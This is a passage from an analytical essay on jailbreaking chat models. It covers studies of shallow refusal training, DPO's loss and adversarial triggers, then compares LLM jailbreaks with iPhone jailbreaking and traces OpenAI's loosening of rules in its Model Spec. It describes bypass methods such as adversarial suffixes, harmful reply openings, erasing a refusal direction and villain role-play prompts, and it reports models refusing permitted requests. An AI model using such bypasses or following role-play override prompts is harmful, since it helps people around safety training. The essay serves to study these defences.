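*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages suppressed unsafe text further into the response than a standard method did. Across three models, total suppression was about three times as large. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of standard training has typically faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. This suggests that shallowness comes at least partly from how developers train refusals.

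### Preference optimisation and fine-tuning

Developers can teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on example answers or by preference optimisation, which includes RLHF. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) attacked 13 open-weight models with adversarial suffixes, or triggers, and found a large difference between the two methods.

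The experiments measured how much adding a trigger to a prompt increased the share of harmful answers. After 100 steps of searching for triggers, the increase was zero for two preference-optimised models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling 7B, and at least 40 percentage points for the fine-tuned models. Triggers optimised directly on Llama 2 13B Chat, with up to 24 hours of computing for each, raised its share by only 4 points on average. Triggers found on one model also rarely worked on the preference-optimised models.

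The fine-tuned models did not look especially weak in ordinary tests. Meade and colleagues trained one to imitate the answers of Llama 2 7B Chat, and it refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the original. But it did not gain the original's resistance to attack, and the search for a trigger succeeded within the first few steps.

However, the study doesn't show that preference optimisation caused the difference. Several of the preference-optimised models had also been through extensive red-teaming, and the models differed in their training data. In the one controlled comparison, the researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model both ways on the same data, and the two versions were about equally easy to attack. Meade and colleagues suggest that the model may have been too small, or the data too limited, for preference optimisation to work well. That may be right, but the main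 finding still comes from comparing finished models that differ in many ways.

The protection is also incomplete. Arditi and colleagues report that suffixes tailored to each request worked on 35% of requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 80% for the fine-tuned Qwen 7B. They also disabled refusal in both kinds of model by erasing a direction. Better training may make the refusal mechanism harder to suppress with a prompt, but may not make the mechanism more robust.

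Some of the weakness may come from before refusal training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took three base models for each of 25 sets of pretraining data. The three differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. The researchers safety-trained each base model in two separate runs, using the same examples in a different order, which produced 150 chat models of 1 billion parameters. They tested which of 3,212 jailbreak prompts worked on each chat model.

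Two chat models built from the same base model were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.81 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data and 0.78 for models from separate runs on different data. Of 91 attack templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs. The pattern persisted when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data for some of the models.

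This fits the finding that refusal training builds on signals already present in the base model. It also means that a developer can't assume that jailbreak test results for one model apply to another made in the same way. But the choice of pretraining data explained about half of the variation in the overall rate of successful jailbreaks. The study used only one general method of safety training, so it can't show how much the choice of method matters.

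### Why one common training method teaches refusal poorly

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that its loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, suits refusal badly. For a refusal s and a harmful answer h, the loss is

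−log σ(β · m), where m = log[π(s|x)/π_ref(s|x)] − log[π(h|x)/π_ref(h|x)]

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin m measures how much training has raised the probability of the refusal relative to that of the harmful answer. As m grows, the training signal shrinks in proportion to 1/(1 + exp(βm)).

With β at 0.5, the value used in the paper's experiments, this factor starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.007 when the margin reaches 10, so training almost stops. The model can reach that margin by making the harmful answer about 22,000 times less likely, without making the refusal any more likely. The probability taken from the harmful answer may go to other answers that the training data doesn't cover, including other harmful ones.

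Zhao and colleagues found signs of this in practice. After a harmful opening, the DPO-trained model assigned refusals a lower probability than the original model did.

The proposed objective has two parts. The first trains the model directly to refuse, including after the start of a harmful answer, and this training signal doesn't fade as the margin grows. The second lowers the probability of known harmful answers. A weighted version gives more weight to words that turn an answer towards refusal, such as "cannot". The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B. The DPO model was also trained with recovery examples, so the comparison with it is fair.

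| Training | Harmful opening supplied | Adversarial suffix | Fluent text found by search | Conversation over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| Recovery examples, as in Qi and colleagues | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| DPO with recovery examples | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
| Two-part objective | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| Two-part objective, weighted | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |
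| Representation rerouting | 33.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 21.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the recovery examples, and the two-part objective added a smaller gain. DPO did clearly worse than simple imitation when the attacker supplied a harmful opening, but about the same against the two kinds of text found by search. This makes it harder to credit preference optimisation itself for the robustness of some models in the trigger study. The range of cases in their training may have mattered more.

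The weighted version kept nearly all of the model's score on a test of everyday reasoning. It also refused slightly more often on a test of excessive caution, 44.0% compared with 40.9%.

No method that trains on refusals helped much against attacks spread over several conversation turns. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the training data contained no long conversations. Representation rerouting, an earlier method that changes a model's internal activity on harmful content, did much better against these attacks and against both kinds of attack text found by search. It did worse when the attacker supplied the opening of the model's reply. The researchers tested a published rerouting model instead of training their own, so differences in training data may explain part of the result.

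### What remains behind the refusal

Erasing a direction adds no information to a model, so anything harmful it then writes must draw on what was already in its weights. The experiment with refusal openings supports this, since one unchanged base model gave harmful answers to 69% or 2% of instructions, depending on a few words at the start of its answer. A model can have both the knowledge to give a harmful answer and a tendency to decline, and refusal training mainly changes which of them shapes the answer.

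These experiments are better evidence that a model is willing to answer harmful requests than that it has the expertise to answer them well. Arditi and colleagues used a safety model to judge whether answers were harmful, not whether they were correct, and one of their examples was a defamatory article that required no special knowledge. The nearly unchanged scores on general tests suggest that the models kept their other knowledge, but those tests don't measure whether a model could guide someone through a dangerous technical project.

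Deeper refusal training doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge either. The model that Qi and colleagues trained to recover from harmful openings still gave harmful answers after further training on harmful examples. The second part of Zhao and colleagues' objective is meant to make a model forget, but they tested it mainly by attacking the model, and an attack can fail either because the knowledge is gone or because it is harder to reach.

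A model's internal signal of harm can also persist after the model has failed to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this signal grows stronger as a harmful answer continues. The signal is hard to detect in the words of the answer, but becomes clear when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Developers might be able to use it to stop a harmful answer partway through.

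## iPhone jailbreaking and why it declined

The word "jailbreak" came to chat models from the iPhone. In the years after 2007, millions of people broke through Apple's restrictions on their own phones, but few do so now. In comparing the two, Sam Altman assumes that people lost interest because Apple gave them what they wanted. The other common explanation is that jailbreaks became hard to get. If the first explanation is right, a chat company might reduce jailbreaking by loosening its rules. If scarcity was the main cause, the company would have to make its models much harder to trick.

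### What a jailbreak does to an iPhone

An iPhone normally runs only software that Apple has approved with a digital signature. It also confines each app to a "sandbox", where it can't reach the operating system or other apps' data. To jailbreak the phone, a hacker finds a bug in Apple's code and writes a program, called an exploit, that uses the bug to turn off the signature check and give the owner root access, the right to change almost anything on the phone. Some jailbreaks, called "untethered", survive a restart. With others, the owner has to run the jailbreak again after each restart, sometimes from a computer.

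People had many reasons to modify the first iPhone. It had no App Store, no games and no copy and paste, and American buyers had to use it on AT&T's network. VICE's *The Life, Death, and Legacy of iPhone Jailbreaking*, published for the phone's tenth anniversary in 2017, describes how quickly hackers responded. George Hotz, who was 17, spent 500 hours freeing an iPhone from AT&T and showed the result on YouTube in August 2007. This was an unlock, not a jailbreak, because Hotz attacked the chip that tied the phone to the network. Soon afterwards, a student named David Wang posted 74-step jailbreaking instructions for Windows users. By October, an owner could jailbreak the phone just by visiting a web page.

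Jay Freeman, a software engineer, launched Cydia in February 2008, a few months before Apple opened the App Store. Cydia offered apps that Apple hadn't approved, along with "tweaks", small programs that changed how the phone looked or behaved. Freeman said in 2011 that Cydia had 4.5 million weekly users. When a group of hackers released a jailbreak called evasi0n in February 2013, people downloaded it more than seven million times in four days.

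Until 2010, it was unclear whether jailbreaking an iPhone was legal in the United States. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans people from breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and the iPhone's operating system, iOS, is a copyrighted work. Apple argued in 2009 that jailbreaking was therefore illegal, though it never sued any jailbreakers. In 2010 the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the US Copyright Office, granted an exemption for phone owners who wanted to run lawfully obtained software. According to iClarified's *iPhone Jailbreak Guide* (2026), an exemption has covered tablets since 2015. Apple can still refuse to service a jailbroken phone, and it can still fix the bugs that jailbreaks need. Jailbreaking declined while it was legal, so the law doesn't explain the decline well.

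### The case that Apple supplied what people wanted

Apple added many features that people had jailbroken their phones to get. In 2013, iOS 7 introduced Control Center, a panel of quick settings similar to one that jailbroken phones had had since 2008. Apple allowed other companies' keyboards in 2014 and added a dark mode in 2019, widgets on the home screen in 2020 and free placement of app icons in 2024. People also had less need to unlock their phones as more networks began selling the iPhone.

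Several people who knew jailbreaking well say they lost interest for this reason. Freeman told VICE that a jailbreak used to provide features that were almost the reason to own the phone, but by 2017 provided only a "small minor modification", and Freeman had stopped recommending it. A writer who had covered jailbreaking for about 15 years reached a similar view in *With iOS 26 over the horizon*, a 2025 opinion piece on iDownloadBlog. The writer no longer used a jailbroken phone every day and reported that many iPhone users wondered why they would ever want one.

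Apple has also had to give up some control over apps, because European Union law has required it since 2024 to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU. Bada (2026), in *La renaissance du jailbreak*, asks who still needs to jailbreak a phone now that the EU has partly opened up the iPhone.

### The case that jailbreaks became scarce

Apple also made the iPhone much harder to break into. With iOS 9 in 2015, it restricted what even a user with root access could change. Apple's head of security, Ivan Krstić, said in 2016 that a jailbreak needed five to ten separate vulnerabilities. In 2021, iOS 15 added a check that undoes changes to the system files when the phone restarts. By mid-2025, there was no public jailbreak for iPhones running anything newer than iOS 16, released in 2022.

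The situation for jailbreakers improved a little in August 2026. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026) reports that the first public jailbreak for iOS 26 appeared 326 days after that version came out. (iOS 26 directly followed iOS 18.) The jailbreak works only on devices with chips from 2018 and 2019. The table shows the newest version of iOS with a public jailbreak for each group of phones that month, according to iClarified.

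| iPhone models | First sold | Newest iOS with a public jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and 17 | 2024–2025 | none |
| 12 to 15 | 2020–2023 | 17.3.1 |
| 11 and second-generation SE | 2019–2020 | 26.0.1 |
| XS and XR | 2018 | 18.7.1 |
| 8 and X | 2017 | 16.7.16 |

Apple had released several updates to iOS 26 by August, and it normally prevents owners from going back to an older version, so someone who kept an iPhone 11 up to date couldn't use the new jailbreak. On phones with newer chips, the jailbreak works only up to iOS 17.3.1. According to the developer's release notes, opa334's *Dopamine 3.0*, this is because nobody has published a way past one of Apple's memory protections in iOS 17.4 or later.

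Jailbreaks for the newest phones exist, but their makers keep them private. In October 2026 the security firm Calif jailbroke an iPhone 18 Pro on stage in Paris. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) describes it as the first untethered jailbreak of current Apple hardware since iOS 9. Calif released neither the tool nor the bugs. It also jailbroke the new iPhone Duo within hours of its launch, again without releasing a tool, according to GadgetBond's *iPhone Duo jailbroken just hours after release* (2026). In November a team showed a jailbreak that persisted in Lockdown Mode, Apple's setting for people at high risk of attack. AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) adds that it survived an update to iOS 27.2.

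Money is one reason to keep a jailbreak private. In December 2016, Luca Todesco, a 19-year-old Italian hacker, jailbroke a reporter's up-to-date iPhone 7 when no public jailbreak for it existed. VICE valued his technique at up to $1 million, based on what dealers in undisclosed bugs were offering. Apple began paying for bug reports that year, with a top reward of $200,000, and by late 2025 it was offering up to $2 million for the most serious attacks. These sums are for complete attacks of the kind spyware makers use, and an ordinary jailbreak bug would earn less. But a hacker who releases a jailbreak publicly may still be giving up a lot of money and showing Apple what to fix. Apple and private security firms also hired many of the best hackers.

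### Which explanation fits better

A Google Trends chart in vale.rocks' *Ode to Gaolbreaking* (2026) shows searches about iOS jailbreaking rising to a peak in 2012, declining slowly from 2013 to 2020 and then levelling off. The chart measures searches relative to all Google searches, so it gives a rough history of public interest but not the number of people who had jailbroken phones.

Interest began to fall while jailbreaks were still easy to get. Hackers released free untethered jailbreaks for iOS 6 and iOS 7 in 2013, for iOS 8 in 2014 and for iOS 9 in 2015, so scarcity can't easily explain the first years of the decline. The timing of Apple's features doesn't fit the decline perfectly either. The App Store, probably the most important addition, opened in 2008, but interest in jailbreaking kept growing for four more years, perhaps partly because the number of iPhone owners was also growing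 quickly. Dark mode and widgets arrived near the end of the decline, too late to have caused most of it.

A better test came when jailbreaks became available again. In September 2019 a researcher published checkm8, an exploit for a bug in the boot ROM, the first code an iPhone runs when it starts. This code is permanently written into the chip, so Apple can't fix the bug with an update. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) estimated that the bug affected hundreds of millions of devices, from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. By November, hackers had used the exploit to build a public jailbreak. Sophos' *Remember the last big jailbreak news?* (2021) reports that in early 2021 another group announced a jailbreak for every device on iOS 11.0 to 14.3, including those with Apple's newest phone chip.

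Searches did not recover noticeably, as they should have if people had mainly been waiting for a jailbreak. This is the best evidence that demand had fallen, but it is imperfect because both later jailbreaks were less convenient than those of 2013. Users had to rerun the checkm8 jailbreak from a computer after every restart, and Apple had already replaced iOS 14.3 with a newer version when the 2021 jailbreak came out.

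The two causes also reinforced each other. Freeman described a "death spiral" in which fewer people jailbreak, so developers make fewer interesting tweaks, so even fewer people have a reason to jailbreak. A shortage of jailbreaks in 2016 could therefore have reduced demand in 2019, because owners who got a jailbreak would have found less to install. If so, the earlier shortage would partly explain why jailbreaking did not recover.

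Download figures would help show whether jailbreaking declined because iPhones gained better features or because exploitable bugs became scarce. Researchers could compare evasi0n's seven million downloads with those of later jailbreaks, each as a share of the phones it worked on. Android is also a useful comparison, because many manufacturers let owners unlock their phones without an exploit. If Android owners also lost interest in modifying their phones, better features would be the more likely explanation.

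Falling demand probably started the decline, and scarcer jailbreaks deepened it from about 2015. This gives some support to the idea that a company can reduce jailbreaking by giving people what they want. But Apple was also making jailbreaks harder for the whole period, so we can't tell what better features would have achieved alone.

### Spyware makers did not lose interest

Spyware makers need many of the same iPhone bugs as hobbyists, because they also have to escape the sandbox and take control of the system, though they do it to someone else's phone without the owner knowing. Their demand for these bugs did not fall when Apple added features that hobbyists had jailbroken their phones to get, such as widgets and dark mode.

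*The Proliferation of DarkSword*, a report by Google's threat researchers, describes a set of exploits that could take over an iPhone completely. Several commercial surveillance companies and suspected state hackers had used it since at least November 2025, against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. At that time, hobbyists had no public jailbreak for most iPhones running the iOS versions it attacked. Another professional spyware kit, Coruna, leaked in full. Calif's *Learning to Jailbreak an iPhone with Claude (Part 1)* uses Coruna as teaching material, since Apple has fixed the bugs.

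Hobbyists have started to use exploits from professional hackers. The August 2026 jailbreak can use the DarkSword exploit or a tidier alternative to it. Two months earlier, a Barcelona company that sells hacking tools to governments had published details of an unpatchable bug in iPhones from 2018 and 2019 (Belic, 2026, *A new unpatchable flaw in Apple chips opens the door*). Nobody had turned that bug into a complete jailbreak by August.

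The number of people jailbreaking their phones is a poor measure of how much harm iPhone exploits do. Hobbyist use fell a long way, but the people most likely to hurt others kept using exploits, and they had the money to pay for ones that hobbyists could no longer find. Similarly, if looser rules for chat models satisfied most of the people who now jailbreak them, the total number of attempts might fall sharply while the number of dangerous attempts stayed the same.

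### How chat models differ

An iPhone jailbreak depends on specific bugs in Apple's code, which Apple can remove from a phone with a software update. Apple fixed four of the six bugs used by the evasi0n jailbreak six weeks after its release. *Apple Active Exploit Chain DarkSword* (2026), an advisory from WASOC, a Western Australian government security centre, lists six bugs used by DarkSword and the iOS version that fixed each one. Apple extended those protections to more devices in April, according to its *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7* (2026).

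A chat model's refusals are a learned tendency, so its developer has no equivalent list of bugs, no faulty line of code to correct, and no clear point at which the problem is fixed. Apple doesn't know all of its bugs either, but it can fix a known bug much more reliably than a developer can stop a known jailbreak of a chat model.

An iPhone also belongs to the person jailbreaking it. The owner can refuse Apple's updates, and many jailbreakers stayed on old versions of iOS to keep their jailbreaks working. The company that runs a hosted chat model can change it overnight, read users' jailbreak attempts and close their accounts. TechRadar's *How to jailbreak ChatGPT* reports that some paying users lost their accounts after using jailbreaks, and that OpenAI studies the prompts people share to find weaknesses. The American exemption for phones wouldn't give these users a right to keep their accounts.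 A model with published weights is closer to an iPhone because users can keep their own copy.

Finding an iPhone exploit has always taken expertise, but using one could take almost none. With the web-page jailbreak of 2007, a visitor could jailbreak the phones on display in an Apple Store by swiping a button on the screen. With a chat model, anyone who can write a sentence can try to find a new jailbreak. The best-defended models now take experts many hours to break, so the difference in the skill needed to find a jailbreak is smaller than it was in 2023.

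AI is also making phone exploits easier to write. Calif used AI models, including some from Anthropic, to analyse Apple's code for errors while preparing the Paris jailbreak. In May, the firm had already used Claude Mythos Preview to write a macOS exploit in five days. Calif says skills that once took years to learn are "becoming a commodity overnight". But its researchers were already experts, so their results don't show that a beginner could do the same.

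The most important difference is that people who jailbreak their own phones mostly risk their own security. In 2015, malware called KeyRaider stole more than 225,000 people's login details from jailbroken iPhones. Other people can lose out too, such as when owners install pirated apps, but the software jailbreakers wanted was usually harmless to strangers. Apple could therefore add most of it to iOS without putting anyone in danger, mainly giving up some control over its product.

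Apple removed one reason to jailbreak iPhones when it allowed third-party keyboards. Developers may similarly be able to permit many requests that chat models now refuse, such as writing a violent story or explaining a medical risk to an adult, with little danger to anyone else. But help with a biological weapon or an attack on a hospital's network could injure people who had no part in the conversation. Developers have to keep refusing those requests, and some people will keep looking for ways around the refusals.

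### The dispute over the word

The essay *Stop calling it “jailbreaking” ChatGPT*, posted on the AI forum LessWrong, argues that the term wrongly suggests a real model locked up behind a polite one. A language model has learned to write as many characters, both kind and cruel, and none of them is its true self. RLHF makes it usually write as a careful assistant, and a jailbreak steers it to a different character.

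In the comments below the essay, one reader replied that people use "jailbreak" in the computing sense of removing a restriction, and that the word fits well. Someone answered that a jailbreak only swaps the assistant's limits for those of another character. A model playing an Italian mobster, for example, probably gives bad advice on breastfeeding. But a further reply pointed out that jailbreaking an iPhone also has drawbacks, such as making it harder to get a repair under warranty.

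Another objection in the same discussion was that the word "jailbreak" makes the user sound at fault. The commenter argued that a researcher who gets a chatbot to threaten people has shown that the model was unsafe all along, and that "misaligned" would be a more honest description. This is partly right, since a jailbreak is evidence about the model as well as the user. But calling every model that can be jailbroken misaligned would obscure the fact that a model that threatens people unprompted is a more urgent problem than one that does so only after someone has spent hours searching for the right words.

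The essay is right that a jailbreak prompt doesn't change the software. An iPhone jailbreak changes how the phone operates, while a jailbreak prompt leaves a chat model's weights unchanged, and a new conversation normally starts with the model's refusals intact. However, experiments on refusal directions partly support the ordinary usage, because they revealed a mechanism inside models that blocks some answers. "Jailbreak" is accurate if it means getting past that mechanism, but misleading when people take the resulting answer to be what the model really thinks.

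## Sam Altman's 2023 prediction and the products that loosened their rules

Many of the first jailbreaks for ChatGPT were role-play prompts. A user described a character who had no rules, or who enjoyed breaking them, and asked the model to answer as that character. By early 2023 people were sharing these prompts on Reddit and other forums, and Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, had started a website called Jailbreak Chat to collect them. Visitors could add prompts, try them and vote on how well they worked, so newcomers didn't have to write their own. *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) reports that ChatGPT declined to explain how to pick a lock, on the grounds that it was illegal, but explained it when playing a villain.

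### What GPT-4 changed

OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, after working on its behaviour for six months using adversarial testing and lessons from ChatGPT. The company's 82% figure, quoted earlier, compares how often GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered requests for disallowed content. It doesn't measure how many known jailbreaks still worked.

In *Report #4*, Albert, who had assumed that the 82% figure was exaggerated, tried every jailbreak prompt on the site, about 70 in all, on the new model. Only seven worked well enough for Albert to call them high-quality jailbreaks. Most of the others could still produce swearing and mildly offensive jokes, but failed completely on requests such as instructions for building a weapon.

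This was one person's judgement, and Albert didn't report how many of the 70 had worked equally well on GPT-3.5. People had also written the prompts for the older model, so the test didn't cover jailbreaks designed for GPT-4. Within a month, a Jailbreak Chat user had sent Albert a prompt that could get GPT-4 to give detailed instructions for making a Molotov cocktail. Wei and colleagues later found another on a sharing site that worked on most of their requests to GPT-4. Someone who wants a forbidden answer needs only one working prompt, so even seven out of 70 are enough if they are on a public website.

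Still, OpenAI had clearly made jailbreaks harder to find. Altman made his prediction about demand just afterward, so the prediction is difficult to test.

### The argument

About a week after GPT-4's release, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Altman how OpenAI could stop people from jailbreaking the model. In Auphonic's transcript, *Sam Altman*, Altman recalls working on jailbreaking an iPhone and says it is strange to be "on the other side of that". He then says OpenAI wants users to have a lot of control over how its models behave, "within some very broad bounds". He argues that "the whole reason for jailbreaking" was that OpenAI hadn't yet figured out how to give people that control, and that the more it solved this problem, "the less need there'll be for jailbreaking".

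Fridman compared this to music piracy, which led to Spotify. Altman replied that people don't really jailbreak iPhones much anymore. He said it had "gotten harder for sure," but that owners can also do a lot more without a jailbreak.

The argument has three parts, any of which could be wrong while the others are right:

- People jailbreak because they want control that the product doesn't give them.
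- The company can give them most of that control and stay within its own bounds.
- People who get what they want from the product stop looking for jailbreaks.

"The whole reason" is too strong, and Altman had given a different reason less than ten minutes earlier. When asked what ChatGPT's millions of users had taught OpenAI about human nature, he said that people are "definitely mostly good" but also want to push on the edges of these systems and try out darker ideas. People with that motive will still want to push on the edges after the company moves them.

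The conclusion that there would be "less need" for jailbreaking is much more modest, though. It only requires that some jailbreakers want things OpenAI could allow, which is almost certainly true. The prediction is interesting only if a large share of jailbreakers want such things.

Altman's passing remark about iPhones getting harder to jailbreak matters because OpenAI, like Apple, was planning to give users more of what they wanted while making jailbreaks harder. If jailbreaking then declined, the decline alone wouldn't show which change caused it.

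OpenAI had a lot to gain if fewer people wanted to jailbreak its models, because it expected outsiders to keep finding ways to do it. Altman told Fridman that the creativity of the world would beat OpenAI and all the red-teamers it could hire, so the company released its models in a way that let it make changes afterwards.

### What the early jailbreakers wanted

Altman's evidence about users was informal, drawn from people he had talked to and posts on Twitter, since nobody at OpenAI was reading all of the conversations. Metz's article is a little more systematic because it names particular people and what they used jailbreaks for. The table lists those uses, with a judgement about whether a developer could simply permit each one.

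| Use of a jailbreak | Could a developer permit it? |
|---|---|
| Explaining how to pick a lock | Probably |
| Predicting the winner of a basketball tournament | Yes |
| Planning to turn all humans into paperclips | Yes, as a joke or a story |
| Imitating Ernest Hemingway's style | It already did |
| Giving directions for building weapons | No |
| Explaining how to make a Molotov cocktail | No |

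Four of the six are harmless or nearly so. The basketball prediction came from Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who wanted a forecast that ChatGPT refused to make. It eventually picked Gonzaga. Altman's argument fits this kind of case best, because the refusal protected nobody in particular and OpenAI could have removed the reason for the jailbreak by letting the model guess.

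Four harmless examples out of six don't show that two-thirds of jailbreaking is harmless. A Bloomberg reporter chose the examples to interest readers, and people who want to hurt someone don't usually tell reporters their plans. The share also depends on whether we count people or requests, since Albert made both harmless and dangerous-looking requests. He may have asked for weapons directions only as a test, but a developer would still have to refuse, because someone who meant to use the answer could send the same words.

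The Hemingway example is odd because ChatGPT would write the imitation without a jailbreak. Albert thought the jailbroken version was closer to Hemingway's concise style. If so, the jailbreak bypassed writing habits that RLHF instils along with refusals. Better control over style would meet this demand without changing what the model refuses. It would only partly satisfy people who thought the training had made the model worse in general, and Albert's phrase in the newsletter, "unlocking the tremendous power of the GPT-4 base model", suggests that some did.

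Other people enjoyed getting past the refusal itself. Albert compared it to a video game in which "you just unlocked that next level". Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research group, saw most of the jailbreaking as "playful hacker behavior", in a tradition going back to the people who tricked the phone system in the 1950s, but also expected less playful uses. Looser rules don't satisfy this motive. If OpenAI allowed answers about lock-picking, someone who had treated getting them as a puzzle would need a harder one, and the harder puzzles are more likely to involve weapons. Loosening the rules could therefore push some hobbyists towards more dangerous requests, even though they have no use for the answers.

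A company can also recruit or pay the people who jailbreak its models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that OpenAI was considering a bounty programme or a network of red-teamers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encourages people to push the limits of its models, but warned that it could suspend or ban users who kept sending prompts that broke its policies. A hobbyist therefore could not be sure whether OpenAI would treat an attempt as help or as abuse. Paying for jailbreaks makes that distinction clearer without requiring the company to loosen its rules. It also increases the number of people looking for jailbreaks, at least openly, which is the opposite of what Altman predicted but may be good for safety.

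Much of what people asked for in 2023 was harmless, and OpenAI could have permitted it. Some people mainly wanted the challenge, and a few of the known uses were things no responsible company would allow. The evidence is too limited to put a percentage on any of these.

### More control, in levels

OpenAI has since given users much more control. The Model Spec, a public document, is its main statement of how it wants its models to behave. A February 2025 update, announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, gave users and developers more room for customisation and adopted the principle that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion. The October version, *Model Spec* (2025), lists helpfulness and freedom for users first among its general principles. It describes the assistant as a tool and commits OpenAI to letting people customise it as much as is "safe and feasible".

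The Spec puts this into practice by giving every instruction a level of authority. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. OpenAI calls this system the chain of command, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) places it at the core of the Spec.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
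| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in its own system messages | Root rules and OpenAI's system messages |
| Developer | Businesses and programmers who build on the model, plus some defaults | Higher levels; developers can also change the defaults |
| User | The person in the conversation, plus some defaults | Higher levels; users can also change the defaults |
| Guideline | OpenAI's weakest defaults | Any of the above, even by implication |

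In these terms, a jailbreak gets a model to follow a user's instruction when a higher-level rule should have taken precedence. If OpenAI moves that rule down to the user or guideline level, the user can get the same answer just by asking. For example, in March 2023 Albert listed swearing among the outputs that jailbreaks, though weakened, could still get from GPT-4. Under the 2025 Spec, avoiding swear words is only a guideline, and asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to override it.

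OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, to avoid being paternalistic. It also gives developers broad latitude, because it expects those who impose overly restrictive rules to lose customers. This reasoning is close to Altman's 2023 argument but adds competition, since a user who finds one product too strict may switch to another instead of jailbreaking it.

OpenAI reserves the root level for rules it considers necessary for everyone. These mostly forbid the model to contribute to catastrophic risks, cause direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the chain of command. Separate "red lines" include bans on helping with cyber, biological or nuclear weapons, terrorism, child abuse and mass surveillance. No user setting can change them. Altman's "very broad bounds" therefore remain, and people whose requests fall outside them have as much reason to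 jailbreak the models as they did in 2023.

The Spec also allows partial answers. For harmful instructions in certain categories, OpenAI requires either a refusal or a "safe completion", in which the model helps as far as it safely can. For example, a person who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix could get a warning about the combinations to avoid without a method for producing a gas. Many people who ask this only want the warning, so a partial answer gives them no reason to keep rephrasing the question to get round a refusal. Someone who wanted the method still wouldn't have it. Partial answers could also make refusals harder to detect, because the user may not notice what the model left out.

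The same document that gives users more freedom also contains instructions against jailbreaks. Under these, a model should not let lower-level text change how it interprets a higher-level rule, whether that text is a command to ignore its instructions or a moral argument. This addresses the conflict that Wei and colleagues called competing objectives by establishing which instruction should take priority. But models have to learn that ranking through training, and they learn it imperfectly. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

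### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI revised the Spec again on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. The new version arranges the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

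OpenAI's updated Model Spec changed little for someone with a reason to jailbreak ChatGPT. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the old version and found the red lines unchanged, the chain of command fundamentally the same, and the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI's explanation of what root rules are for now puts more emphasis on personal privacy and breaking the law, and less on physical harm. OpenAI also explains more fully how a model should treat a user's bad decisions. The model can point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would want on reflection as a decision the user has made.

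OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed rules about style, which should now follow users' preferences more closely, according to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick. This helps people like Albert, who wanted better imitations of Hemingway. KIberblick also points out that OpenAI still says its production models do not fully reflect the Spec, as it did a year earlier. A model may therefore refuse a request that the Spec permits, because OpenAI can change the Spec overnight, but a learned refusal persists until OpenAI retrains the model or steers it with other instructions.

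### The adult content that never arrived

Erotica was the clearest test of Altman's prediction. Adults can legally read and write it in much of the world, ChatGPT refuses to produce it, and allowing it wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would allow it for verified adults.

Altman explained why OpenAI had tightened its rules and now planned to loosen them to the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, recorded that month. Over the summer, OpenAI had heavily restricted ChatGPT, particularly to protect teenagers, and had also become worried about people in a mental health crisis. Role-play and fiction were part of the problem, because a model playing a character or writing a book might encourage a user's delusions. Altman said the restrictions annoyed most users. With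 age checks and new mental health protections, OpenAI planned to bring back the earlier freedoms and in some cases go further. Altman's principle was that "we treat our adult users like adults", with an exception for adults in a psychiatric crisis.

Altman estimated that people close to losing their grip on reality made up a few basis points (hundredths of 1%) of users. In the same interview, he put ChatGPT's weekly users at 10% of the world, or roughly 800 million people, so each basis point is about 80,000 users. A rule that is pointless for more than 99.9% of users can still protect a couple of hundred thousand. This makes the choice harder than the phrase "treat adults like adults" suggests, although it doesn't show that restricting everyone was the best way to protect those people.

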